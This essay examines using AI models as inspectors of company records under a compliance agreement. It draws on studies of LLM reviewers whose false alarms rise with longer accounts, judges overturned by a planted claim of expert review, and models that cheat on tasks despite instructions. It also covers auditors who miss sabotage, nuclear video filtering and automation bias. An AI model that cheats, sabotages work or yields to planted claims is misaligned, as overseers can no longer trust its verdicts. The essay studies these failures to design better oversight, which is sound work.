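Any inspector that sometimes errs has to trade misses against false alarms. The prototype's designers lean towards false alarms, because a company can appeal against a wrong flag. A's and B's drafters could express the same preference by telling the model to flag an approval whenever it has serious doubts. How much evidence justifies a serious doubt would still be left to the model, and experiments show that this threshold can change with how the evidence looks.

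Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models act as quality-control reviewers on 19 small compliance tasks. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The reviewer sees four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either meets every criterion or breaks exactly one. If it breaks one, at least one of the excerpts reveals the breach. The reviewer must accept or reject the recommendation.

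The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence constant and changed only the assistant's account of its own work. Every reviewer judged each recommendation at four levels of detail. The first level had no account, the second had a four-step summary, the third went through the criteria one by one, and the fourth added a claim to have double-checked the criterion at issue. That claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt carried a label naming its restaurant. With three repetitions, this produced 4,551 usable judgments.

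The reviewers caught at least 99% of errors at every level, but they rejected more correct work when the accounts were longer. Without labels on the evidence, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest. Chen and colleagues analyze this using signal detection theory. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a reviewer can tell flawed work from sound work, hardly changed, going from 2.42 to 2.68. The criterion (c), which measures how readily the reviewer rejects work, fell from −0.94 to −1.58, and a lower value means the reviewer rejects more readily.

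In about 60% of these false alarms, the reviewer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Labels eliminated that complaint, but false alarms still rose with the length of the account in the three open-weight models: from 5% to 30% for Google's Gemma, from 26% to 54% for MiniMax and from 25% to 65% for Alibaba's Qwen. The rates for the two Claude models hardly changed. In roughly half of the remaining false alarms, the reviewer rejected a recommendation as wrong because no excerpt confirmed one of the criteria.

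An inspector that did the same to chief scientists would be a serious problem, because records seldom prove that someone weighed a decision. Suppose A makes 100 approvals, 98 of which are real decisions. At Gemma's labelled rates, the inspector would wrongly flag about 5 of the 98 if A's files contained only the evidence, and about 29 if A had attached a thorough account of its approval process, so documenting more would make A look worse. The result would also depend on which model was randomly drawn, because with the longest accounts Qwen's false alarm rate was more than twice Gemma's.

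The parties might try to control the threshold by having the model state its confidence and ignoring flags below a certain level. This would have helped with Gemma, whose confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it rightly accepted one. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 for wrong rejections and 94.9 for right acceptances, so no cut-off would have separated the two.

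Chen and colleagues studied restaurant recommendations, which are very different from training runs, and always left the decisive evidence in plain view. Their study therefore provides little evidence about whether a polished account could conceal a nominal approval that the company had taken care to hide. It also can't establish that being open-weight causes the problem, because the five models also differ in size, developer and training. The parties to a plan should measure a candidate model's false alarms on approvals they know to be sound, using the kind of paperwork that companies actually produce.

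### Claims that someone else has already checked

An inspector that can search the records itself ought to be harder to sway. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four AI judges that could run code, query databases and open files. The judges had to determine whether another agent had completed a task, such as moving 200 rows of data into a new database. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts from each judge on each case, then repeated the process with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

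This false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had previously got right. The rate varied across the five sets of tasks and was lower on software repairs, where the judge could run tests, than on tasks involving files. Every judge changed some correct verdicts on every set. Brown and colleagues suspect that verdicts are more stable where a judge can verify the result directly, but they did not measure this. If they are right, verdicts on the example rule would probably be less stable, because no test can show whether somebody decided.

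The judges did not usually change their verdicts for lack of evidence. A second AI system compared each changed verdict with the same judge's work on the case without the note. It attributed 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes to over-trust, meaning that the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the supposed expert. These two judges also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

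In an AI inspection, such a note might come from the inspection system itself. With millions of records to read, the parties would probably have a cheap model screen them and pass the suspicious ones to a better model. If the better model is told that the screener marked an approval as a breach, its check is no longer independent. Brown and colleagues found that a claim attributed to an earlier AI judge had less influence than one attributed to an expert, but its influence was still substantial. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did, so a screener's false alarm could be especially hard to undo. The drafters can avoid some of this by having the record passed on without the screener's opinion.

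The company could also plant a note, such as a memo in which its lawyers certify that the chief scientist made an independent decision. Placing a claim in the middle of the material under review had roughly half the effect of placing it in the judge's instructions. The signed plan protects the instructions, since neither party can alter them later, but it doesn't control the wording of A's own files. The plan also lets the parties choose neutral wording for the instructions, which matters because asking a judge to check for a fault influenced it far less than asserting that the fault was there.

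### Cases the drafters did not foresee

Suppose the chief scientist is on leave and a deputy approves the run after careful study, or a run starts below the threshold for "large" and grows through a series of small extensions that nobody treats as decisions. Fixed code given a case its instructions didn't cover would stop or follow whatever default its programmers had written. A language model will nearly always produce an answer, and B could not tell from a bare "no breach" that the parties had never discussed the case.

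The obvious remedy is to let the model answer "cannot determine" and pass the case to people, but it might not do so when it should. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, let two small open-weight models keep a proposal, replace it, or escalate it if they could not verify the comparison. Neither escalated once in 288 reviews, although both made many mistakes. The tasks contained all the information the models needed, so the models had less reason to escalate than an AI inspector facing a situation its instructions don't cover. Still, a plan that relies on the model to notice when its instructions don't cover a case should be tested on such cases.

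Some failures result from missing information. To interpret an approval, the model may need to know how A's computing clusters assign work, or that a certain committee meets without taking minutes. A could also route a run through systems that the plan does not cover. The prototype's designers propose that a human auditor study the company from the inside, choose the questions worth asking and turn each into a plan. The auditor would return periodically to check that the plans still cover the real systems and to look for new questions. A person would still be responsible for noticing what the rule's drafters overlooked, but only during visits, and the existing plans would run unchanged between them.

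### Appeals

A company that the inspector flags has a limited time to appeal. The designers reason that if a flag is wrong, some context must exist that would show the error, and the company has a strong incentive to produce it. The company can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo that confused the model, and have the program run again. It can also propose a further question whose answer would clear it. For example, if the model mistook an internal product's name for a public figure's, a second query could show the mistake. The same kind of box evaluates both types of appeal using signed prompts, so that neither party can use the appeal to extract secrets or widen the inspection.

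A dishonest company could resubmit slightly different versions until one passed. The box therefore records every appeal in a permanent public ledger and, if the appeal succeeded, adds a few words on what changed. Readers of the ledger would be suspicious of forty rejected attempts, but not of a single corrected spelling.

The designers' reasoning holds for some mistakes under the example rule. Suppose the inspector flags an approval because the chief scientist never opened the safety results. A could have the box check whether the scientist's calendar and the building's entry records show a two-hour meeting with the safety team the day before. But a scientist who thought the matter over alone on a walk would have no such evidence, and the mistaken flag would stand. A company that had merely obtained a signature could also arrange meetings and write memos for a later appeal. So whether a company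 has exonerating evidence is an imperfect guide to whether it broke the rule. Letting the accused company edit the data is also riskier here than with a typing error, because the data are the evidence of what happened.

The parties also have to decide how much power the reviewing model should have. Ali compared two arrangements in which one model reviewed another's choice among seven policy options. The correct choice was the option with the best overall result among those that respected a protected limit. When the reviewer could replace any choice, each of the two models changed 85 of 96 correct choices into worse ones. In the second arrangement, the reviewer could replace a choice only if it produced a record, checkable by code, showing that the original choice broke the limit and the new one did not. This requirement preserved all 96 correct choices and, on these tasks, repaired violations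 just as well.

But the gate also stopped reviewers from improving choices that were permissible but second-best. On a different set of tasks, about selecting public projects, it lowered the share of such choices that ended up optimal by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other. These results may not carry over to treaty appeals, because the models were small and hearing an appeal differs from picking a policy option. Still, a similar gate would be sensible for appeals. The reviewing model could cancel a flag only by citing a specific record, and code would confirm that the record exists and predates the approval. Code could not confirm that the cited message shows a person deciding, so the reviewing model would again make the final judgment on that question, unless the parties let a court or another human body hear the appeal.

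### Whether a signed plan makes the inspector an instrument

The table divides the work between the people who write the plan and the model that carries it out.

| Step | What people choose once, in the plan | What the model settles in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the records | Which systems and dates to include | Which passages matter |
| Defining "actually decide" | The prompt and any examples in it | Whether this approval fits the prompt |
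| Choosing the model | One model, or a list for a random draw | Nothing |
| Setting the threshold | What to do when in doubt | How much doubt there is |
| Handling unforeseen cases | Whether "cannot determine" is a permitted answer | Whether the case calls for that answer |
| Ruling on an appeal | The deadline and the kinds of evidence allowed | Whether the evidence clears the company |

Defenders of the design can reply that nothing in the right-hand column involves authority. The parties chose and signed the question, the model and the form of the answer, and the processor proves that nothing else ran. The model would be like a breathalyser that both sides had calibrated, and its finding would belong to them.

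This is correct for the steps in code. When A and B agree that an approval must predate the run, they have decided every possible case, and the computer only compares two dates. For the steps that use a model, they have agreed on a procedure without knowing what the result will be. Two companies that sign an arbitration clause also choose the arbitrator and the question. Their consent makes the arbitrator's authority legitimate, much as authorisation by Congress can make a delegation lawful, but the arbitrator still decides the dispute.

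An instrument should also follow its instructions, which current models do not always do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the instructions made cheating more common. Even if the parties sign a prompt that tells the inspector to read every message, the inspector may still skip some.

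Some models also give different answers when given the same input again. In the restaurant study, MiniMax's decisions differed across three identical runs in 16.8% of cases, compared with about 1% for the Claude models. The parties could turn off most of this randomness with a setting in the plan. The model would then repeat its answer, but that answer could still depend on how A happened to write its files.

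The reply becomes stronger if the parties rehearse before they sign. Suppose A and B invent 200 approvals, and each records its own judgment on every one before seeing the model's. They agree on 170, and the model matches them on 165 of those. For new approvals like those 170, the inspector would mostly be applying a standard the parties share, and it would be fair to call it their instrument. The parties have no shared standard for the other 30, so they could write the plan to send approvals of that kind to people rather than have the model settle a dispute that they could not settle themselves.

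## What human inspectors no longer see once a machine filters the records

A plan that sends difficult approvals to people works only if the AI inspector identifies them as difficult. With millions of records to check, the inspector would have to filter them, passing a small share to human verifiers and setting the rest aside. This step can move more authority to the machine than any later one, because nobody reviews a record that the machine never flagged. When the inspector flags an approval, the company can appeal, a person can open the file and a board can reject the finding, but human verifiers don't know to look for a breach that the inspector missed.

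Nuclear inspectors already rely on filters of this kind to review surveillance video.

### The Euratom video tool

Cameras in the EU's nuclear installations record what happens between on-site inspections. Safeguards inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, review the footage in Luxembourg to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material from its declared use. The EU has around 100 nuclear power plants and many other fuel-cycle installations, so the cameras produce thousands of hours of video. According to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, inspectors spend several person-days reviewing a single month of footage from some facilities.

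In May 2026 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre announced an AI tool that cuts the number of events needing focused manual review by 98%. Its *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) gives the example of a six-month period in which that number fell from 700 to 11. Euratom's inspectors are now introducing the tool across the EU.

Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026) that the tool trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest in its view. Each model combines a large pretrained vision model with a small classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer about the activity of interest. An inspector trains the classifier by labelling images. To shorten this work, the software selects which images the inspector labels (active learning) and copies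 each label to similar images (label propagation). An earlier version, which the team described in *Active learning for image retrieval via visual similarity metrics and semantic features* (2024), took minutes to train for one camera and needed no labelled data to start with.

*Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* explains the reasons for this design. Facilities differ too much for one model to suit them all, and the footage is too sensitive to send to outside labellers. The inspectors who would otherwise have watched the footage also decide what counts as relevant, so they control what the model learns and keep some real authority.

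Inspectors review the remaining events, visit the sites and judge what the footage means. The Joint Research Centre promises "full human oversight" and says that the tool is "still spotting everything that matters". The promise is easy to believe for the 11 events that inspectors watch, but for the 689 that the tool discards, it depends on the tool missing nothing that matters. The Joint Research Centre says that the models go through lengthy testing with inspectors, and Casado-Coscolla and colleagues report on a validation campaign at the inspectorates. But the announcement doesn't give a miss rate or mention whether anyone still checks a share of the discarded events.

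Inspectors can measure misses by running the tool on footage they have already reviewed in full and counting the relevant events it leaves out. But relevant events are rare. Even if all 11 events in the example were relevant and the tool caught every one, the sample would be too small to show that the tool is reliable. A tool that catches only 76% of relevant events would still catch all 11 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score could not rule out a 76% catch rate at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out any catch rate below 95% would require a perfect score on 59 relevant events. Inspectors could reach that number by pooling events from several cameras, but each camera has its own model, so a good average could hide a poor model.

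### What inspectors saw before

Inspectors used filters long before they used AI. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* describes the older method, in which software detects scene changes inside areas the inspector has marked. The 700 events may have come from such a filter. The method can work well for regular processes, but only if the inspector knows the facility well enough to mark the right areas.

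Machine-learning filters may miss less than the filters they replace. At the IAEA, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, trained models to recognise the movement of spent fuel casks, the heavy containers that carry used reactor fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage. In tests, the models were far more accurate than the usual motion detection. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, add that automating parts of the work would let the IAEA systematically review more imagery. A filter takes little away from inspectors if they were never going to watch most of the footage closely.

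Inspectors can also save time by viewing a compressed version of a whole recording rather than selected parts in full. VideoZoom, an older tool from the Joint Research Centre, condenses the recording into summary images, arranges them by time like a storyboard, and lets the inspector zoom in on whatever looks odd. This would be harder with company records, because a person can scan a page of pictures much faster than a page of summarised messages.

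People can overlook what a machine leaves unmarked, even when it stays on the screen. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked participants, most of them recruited online, to search images for a letter T among similar shapes. In some conditions, a simulated model drew boxes around supposed targets. Participants were right 79% of the time without the boxes, and even a model that was right only half the time improved their overall score. But they often missed more than half of the targets the model left unmarked, and they did worse on these as the model became more accurate. They could reject a wrong box by looking inside it, but to find an unmarked target they had to search the whole image.

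A small group of nuclear fuel-cycle experts did better. When they searched photographs for cooling towers, they were no less accurate with wrong model outputs than with no model. Trained inspectors may therefore be harder to mislead on familiar material. Gastelum and colleagues still recommend that developers accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, because people find false alarms easier to correct.

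### What the IAEA's workshop reserved for people

The IAEA brought 30 outside AI experts to Vienna from 27 to 29 January 2025 to discuss AI in nuclear verification. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the agency's summary of the workshop, reports that AI already makes the review of surveillance footage more effective and efficient. It also states that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, the agency's formal judgments about a state's nuclear material, and that people must validate the systems' output and keep control of both findings and conclusions. The summary's remarks on what AI cannot do have quickly become outdated, but the agency could keep its policy on the division of roles however capable the systems become.

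This policy protects the finding and the verdict better than it protects the filtering that comes before them. An inspector can check a flag by watching the clip, but confirming that the filter missed nothing would require watching the rest of the footage, which is the work the filter was meant to save. The workshop recommended quality controls throughout a system's life, and these could include regular checks of discarded material, but the summary doesn't specify how much to check. The agency had recognised the problem earlier. In October 2021, *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) listed a need to penalise misses in particular when training surveillance models.

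The IAEA's cask system also goes slightly beyond filtering, since it can fill in a report template with a list of predefined activities for the inspector to analyse and interpret. An inspector who starts from a completed list may check the entries carefully without asking what is missing.

### Ten million records and five misses

An example shows how much the filter could determine under an AI agreement. Suppose the companies have 10 million records for one year, 100 of which reveal a real breach of the example rule. The filter catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the records that show no breach.

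| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of a breach | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent records | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Human verifiers would receive about 10,100 flags, fewer than one in a hundred of them genuine. Whether they could review that many well is a separate question. The machine would clear the other 99.9% of the records without human review.

This is still a large gain over having no filter. If the same people read 10,100 records chosen at random, they would have about a one in ten chance of finding a breach. With the filter, the records they read include 95 breaches. A defender of AI inspection could fairly argue that people were never able to answer the question now left to the filter, and that the filter lets them judge breaches they would otherwise have missed.

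That defence depends on the 95% figure, which nobody can confirm from the flags. If the filter caught 95 breaches, the human verifiers would receive the same number of flags and find 95 breaches among them whether the records contained 100 breaches or 1,000. They therefore could not tell a filter that misses 5% of breaches from one that misses about 90%.

Whoever sets the filter's threshold also decides how many breaches people never see. An inspectorate with too few staff to review 10,100 flags might raise the threshold until it received only 1,000, and the number of missed breaches would probably rise too. A budget committee could make that choice by limiting staff, without realising that it affects compliance inspection.

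### Reading a sample of the unflagged records

An obvious check is to have people read some of the unflagged records, chosen at random. Suppose they read a fraction f of the pile and the pile contains k misses. Each miss has a probability of 1 − f of staying out of the sample, so the probability that all of them stay out is approximately (1 − f)^k. The probability that the sample contains at least one miss is therefore

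1 − (1 − f)^k

For a sample of 3,000 records, f is about 0.0003. If the pile contains five misses, the probability of drawing at least one is 0.15%. With 500 misses, it is still only about 14%, so the sample would probably be clean. The probability reaches 95% at about 10,000 misses, so a clean sample rules out only that many or more at 95% confidence.

The table gives the same calculation for larger samples. The third column is calculated assuming that the filter has caught 95 breaches, and the last assuming ten minutes per record and 1,800 working hours a year.

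| Records read, all clean | Misses ruled out at 95% confidence | Lowest catch rate still possible | Work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 10,000 or more | about 1% | 3 months |
| 30,000 | about 1,000 or more | about 9% | 3 years |
| 300,000 | about 100 or more | about 50% | 28 years |
| 1 million | about 30 or more | about 77% | 93 years |
| 4.5 million | 5 or more | about 95% | 417 years |

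To rule out five misses, inspectors would have to read nearly half the pile, which defeats the purpose of having a filter. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that a reader recognises every breach in the sample. A clean sample of 3,000 is still useful if the parties fear a complete failure, such as a software fault that stops the filter from flagging anything in one language, but it can't show that the filter works well.

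Sampling works much better in factories. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a system that looks for scratches and dust on sensors for a particle detector. Inspectors see every image the system marks as anomalous, plus 10% of those it marks as normal. In a test on 5,030 images, the system missed 2.54% of the anomalous ones and wrongly flagged 6.25% of the normal ones. A 10% sample can reveal a lot when there are a few thousand images and defects are fairly common. In the example with 10 million records, inspectors would have to read a million of them for a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five misses.

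Another reason the factory mixes in normal images is that inspectors who saw only images the system had picked out would tend to approve them all as anomalous. An AI inspectorate could easily do the same by adding a few unflagged records to the queue without marking them. This would also show whether its reviewers judge the records themselves or assume that the machine had a reason to send them.

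If the filter gives each record a score for suspicion, inspectorates could also choose the sample by score and have people read the 50,000 records just below the threshold. This would catch breaches that the filter nearly flagged. But a breach that a company had disguised well might have one of the lowest scores, and this sample would miss it.

### Planting breaches whose answers are known

A seeded test does not require waiting for rare events. Suppose experts write 300 records that reveal a breach, mix them into the 10 million and count how many the filter flags. If it flags 285, the estimated catch rate is 95%. The standard error is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 300, or about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. The true catch rate for breaches like those in the test is probably between 92.5% and 97.5%.

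Human verifiers can estimate how many breaches the filter missed by planting records of breaches and measuring the share it flags. If the filter caught 95 real breaches and this test puts its catch rate between 92% and 97%, it probably missed between three and eight. The verifiers couldn't have learned this from a sample of any practical size. The test also requires very little reading, because a program can count how many planted records the filter flagged.

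All of this assumes that the planted breaches resemble the real ones. Suppose a fifth of real breaches are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the filter catches none of those. The filter would still score 95% on the test but catch only 76 of 100 real breaches. Planting 3,000 cases instead of 300 would narrow the margin of error, but the test would still overstate the share of real breaches the filter catches.

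Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* that images specific to nuclear proliferation may be limited because they are sensitive, history offers few cases and a violator could take many different routes. They are mainly concerned with training models, but a seeded test needs the same kinds of examples. An agreement on who decides would start with no history of violations. Artificial examples are a partial remedy. Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022), in *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, trained detectors on synthetic images combined with a small number of real ones, with promising results in a laboratory. But a convincing picture of a container is probably easier to produce than a convincing set of messages from a company that is hiding something.

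It also matters who writes the planted records. Company A knows its staff, projects and writing habits, so it could write realistic cases, but it would benefit from easy ones that made the filter look reliable. Its rival B has an incentive to write hard cases but can't read A's files to get the details right. As a compromise, code inside the sealed processor could alter real approvals that both sides accept as sound. For example, it could delete the log entry showing that the chief scientist opened the safety results, along with her messages about them. The altered file would keep A's names and style, and A could not warn anyone about it because the change would happen after A had handed over its records.

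Files made this way would test whether the filter notices missing evidence, but a company that wanted to hide a nominal approval would more likely add false evidence, such as a memo recording a discussion that never took place. B's experts could write templates for such memos and have the code fill in the names. They would need new templates regularly, since companies would learn from each inspection which approvals had been flagged.

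### What a finding of "no breach" means

Nuclear inspectors distinguish a search that found nothing from one they could not complete. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's governing board in June, notes that in Ukraine the agency "did not find indications" of a proliferation concern. The agency could not draw any conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. An AI inspector allowed to report only "breach" or "no breach" would lose this distinction. It would have to give the same answer for a company with clean files as for one that had withheld half its files, unless the parties had agreed to count missing files as a breach.

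Even with complete files, how strongly a finding of no breach counts as evidence depends on how often the filter catches revealing records. Suppose B believes there is a 10% chance that A has committed a breach and left one record that reveals it. If the filter would catch such a record 95% of the time, and people correctly dismiss any false alarms, a finding of no breach reduces that chance to about 0.6%. If the filter would catch it only 50% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. If the filter can't recognise that kind of breach, the chance stays at 10%, even though the finding is worded the same way.

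A more informative finding would give the records the inspector searched, the share of planted breaches it caught and the kinds of breach the test included. When a finding was clean, the board could then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or have people look further.

The filter doesn't need to catch every breach to be useful, because one confirmed breach could justify a full human investigation of the rest. If a company broke the rule ten times and each breach had an independent 5% chance of escaping the filter, the chance that all ten escaped would be negligible. But the company would probably use the same disguise each time, so a filter that missed one breach might well miss them all.

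### Why fuel casks are easier to filter than decisions

The Euratom result is encouraging for filters that look for physical activity. A fuel cask is large, and moving one from a pond to dry storage takes it past fixed cameras. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) reached a mean average precision of 92.9% in finding casks in 475 surveillance images. This score shows that casks are fairly easy for a model to recognise, but it is not a catch rate, because it combines how many casks the model finds with how many of its detections are wrong.

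A nominal approval is a breach because nobody weighed the risks, but it doesn't look like one in the records. The evidence may also be spread over several records. An approval at 14:02, a recommendation that arrived at 14:00 and a calendar showing the chief scientist on a flight all look ordinary until someone puts them together, so a filter that checks records one at a time would pass all three.

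A company writes its own memos and messages and can adapt them to the filter, while a plant operator can't easily change how a cask looks to an inspectorate's camera. Two inspectors who watch the same clip will also usually agree on whether a cask moved, but they may disagree on whether an approval involved a real decision. If A and B can't agree on this for 30 of 200 invented approvals, they can't agree on how many real breaches a filter has missed either, and the count of 100 in the numerical example has no firm basis.

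Nuclear inspectors have another advantage because video is only one of their sources. They return to the sites regularly and check the material itself, so they might still discover a cask movement that the filter missed. A decision leaves no comparable material to check afterwards. Interviews with staff could provide some independent evidence, though memories of an approval fade and the employer may have coached the staff.

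Because large training runs are few, people could read the approval file for every one, even if the AI inspector had flagged nothing. The inspector would search the 10 million records for material related to each file, and it could still leave out the one message showing that the scientist never looked at the results. The parties would also need an independent way to confirm that A had declared every run, perhaps from the chips' power use. Deployments may be too numerous for people to review each one.

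## Whether people can check a finding the machine has made

When an AI inspector reports a breach, a person can open the file and check whether the report is right. Most designs for AI inspection depend on this check. The check is meaningful only if the reviewer has enough time, access to the evidence, the skill to form an independent view, and the power to reverse the finding.

Suppose the AI inspector reports that a chief scientist signed off on a training run without really deciding on it. To check this, a human reviewer needs time to read the approval file and the related messages. She has to see the originals, because the inspector chose the extracts in its report. She must also know enough about training runs to realise that a two-line approval can follow a month of argument. And rejecting the finding should not cause her more trouble than confirming it.

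An inspectorate can hire more people so that its inspectors have more time to check the machine's findings. Getting access to the parties' records is harder, because the parties want to keep them secret. Inspectors can also lose the skill to check findings over years of relying on a machine.

### Ten thousand flags and 95 breaches

In the example with 10 million records, the filter produces about 10,095 flags, of which 95, or just under 1%, are real breaches. If the AI inspector reports every flag as a finding of breach and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take about 2,500 hours a year, which is less than two full-time jobs. At an hour each, they would occupy five or six people, whom an international inspectorate could easily afford.

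Reviewers' accuracy is the bigger problem. If they reject half of the 10,000 false findings and confirm all 95 real ones, 98% of the findings they confirm will be wrong. The table shows this percentage for better reviewers, assuming they always recognise a real breach.

| Share of false findings that reviewers reject | False findings confirmed | Real breaches confirmed | Share of confirmed findings that are real |
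|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 95 | 2% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 99% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

Even if reviewers spotted 99 out of 100 false findings, a confirmed finding would be about as likely to be wrong as right. More rounds of review could help. If seven reviewers each rejected half of the false findings that reached them, about 78 would remain. Each round would be shorter than the last, and all seven would take about 5,100 hours. But the figure of 78 assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If an ambiguous log entry misleads the first six reviewers, it will probably mislead the seventh too.

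### How often people accept a wrong answer

In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, and cite an experiment with 2,784 participants. They say the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran that experiment with US residents recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. The rules for what counted as correct appeared at the bottom of every screen.

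Participants caught 82% of the errors in which digits had changed and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the rules to spot. Settling a dispute over whether someone "actually decided" is more like catching this last kind of error than the other two. If reviewers rejected only 31% of false findings, 6,900 of the 10,000 would remain.

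A 75p bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was too small or the task was too hard. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others did. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly differed (68% with the requirement and 66% without). An inspectorate that required a written justification only for rejecting a finding would probably get more confirmations of both correct and incorrect findings.

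Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), and their correct judgments took no longer than their mistakes. A log of how long a reviewer had a file open is therefore weak evidence that she checked it well, and so is a log of how long a chief scientist spent on the safety results. Taking more time may still help, since slower participants were more accurate once a statistical model controlled for age, attitudes and other factors.

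About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those with a favourable view let more errors through than the sceptics did. An inspectorate that recruits reviewers from the AI industry, where it would find the most expertise, may therefore get people less inclined to doubt the machine.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so Beck and colleagues can't separate the missed errors that resulted from trust in the AI from those people would have made on their own. This distinction matters less to an inspectorate estimating how many false findings will survive than to one looking for a remedy, since warnings about automation bias won't help people who don't understand the rule.

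Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

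Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, also did better than the general public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features, in ten seconds or less each. After answering, the cadets received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey in nine countries.

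On the easier images, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the gap but say they can't prove it. Cadets are not yet serving officers, and identifying an aircraft in seconds is very different from judging an approval file.

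Training did not seem to make cadets more willing to accept good advice. In about 45% of trials in both groups, participants did not switch to the AI's correct answer, though Kahn and colleagues caution that some may simply have been confident in their first answer. A reviewer who often overrules a machine is not necessarily a good one, because the machine may be right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but whose crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

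A more accurate inspector could also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

Long, technical records may be too hard for even motivated experts to check. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors checking long research records with AI help did little better than chance at telling sabotaged work from honest work, and that the best AI models probably did somewhat better.

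### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency divided work between a machine and officials in a similar way, using a system called MiDAS to find and punish people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS followed fixed rules, known as logic trees, and was far simpler than an AI inspector. But the staff who handled its cases, much like reviewers of AI findings, had to judge fraud findings that a machine had generated.

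The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG* describes how MiDAS looked for discrepancies between a claimant's records and an employer's, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the program automatically made a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The program could not determine intent. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages to collect it.

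The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports a higher error rate, 93%, from an earlier, partial review.

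The difference suggests that people prevented some errors, though perhaps fewer than the two percentages imply. The cases were not assigned at random, so the investigators may have received those with stronger evidence. Nearly 10,000 findings were wrong even with an investigator involved.

The court's account helps explain why. Staff applied the same logic trees as the machine, which required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer the questionnaire. An official who followed them could not clear a person who had not answered.

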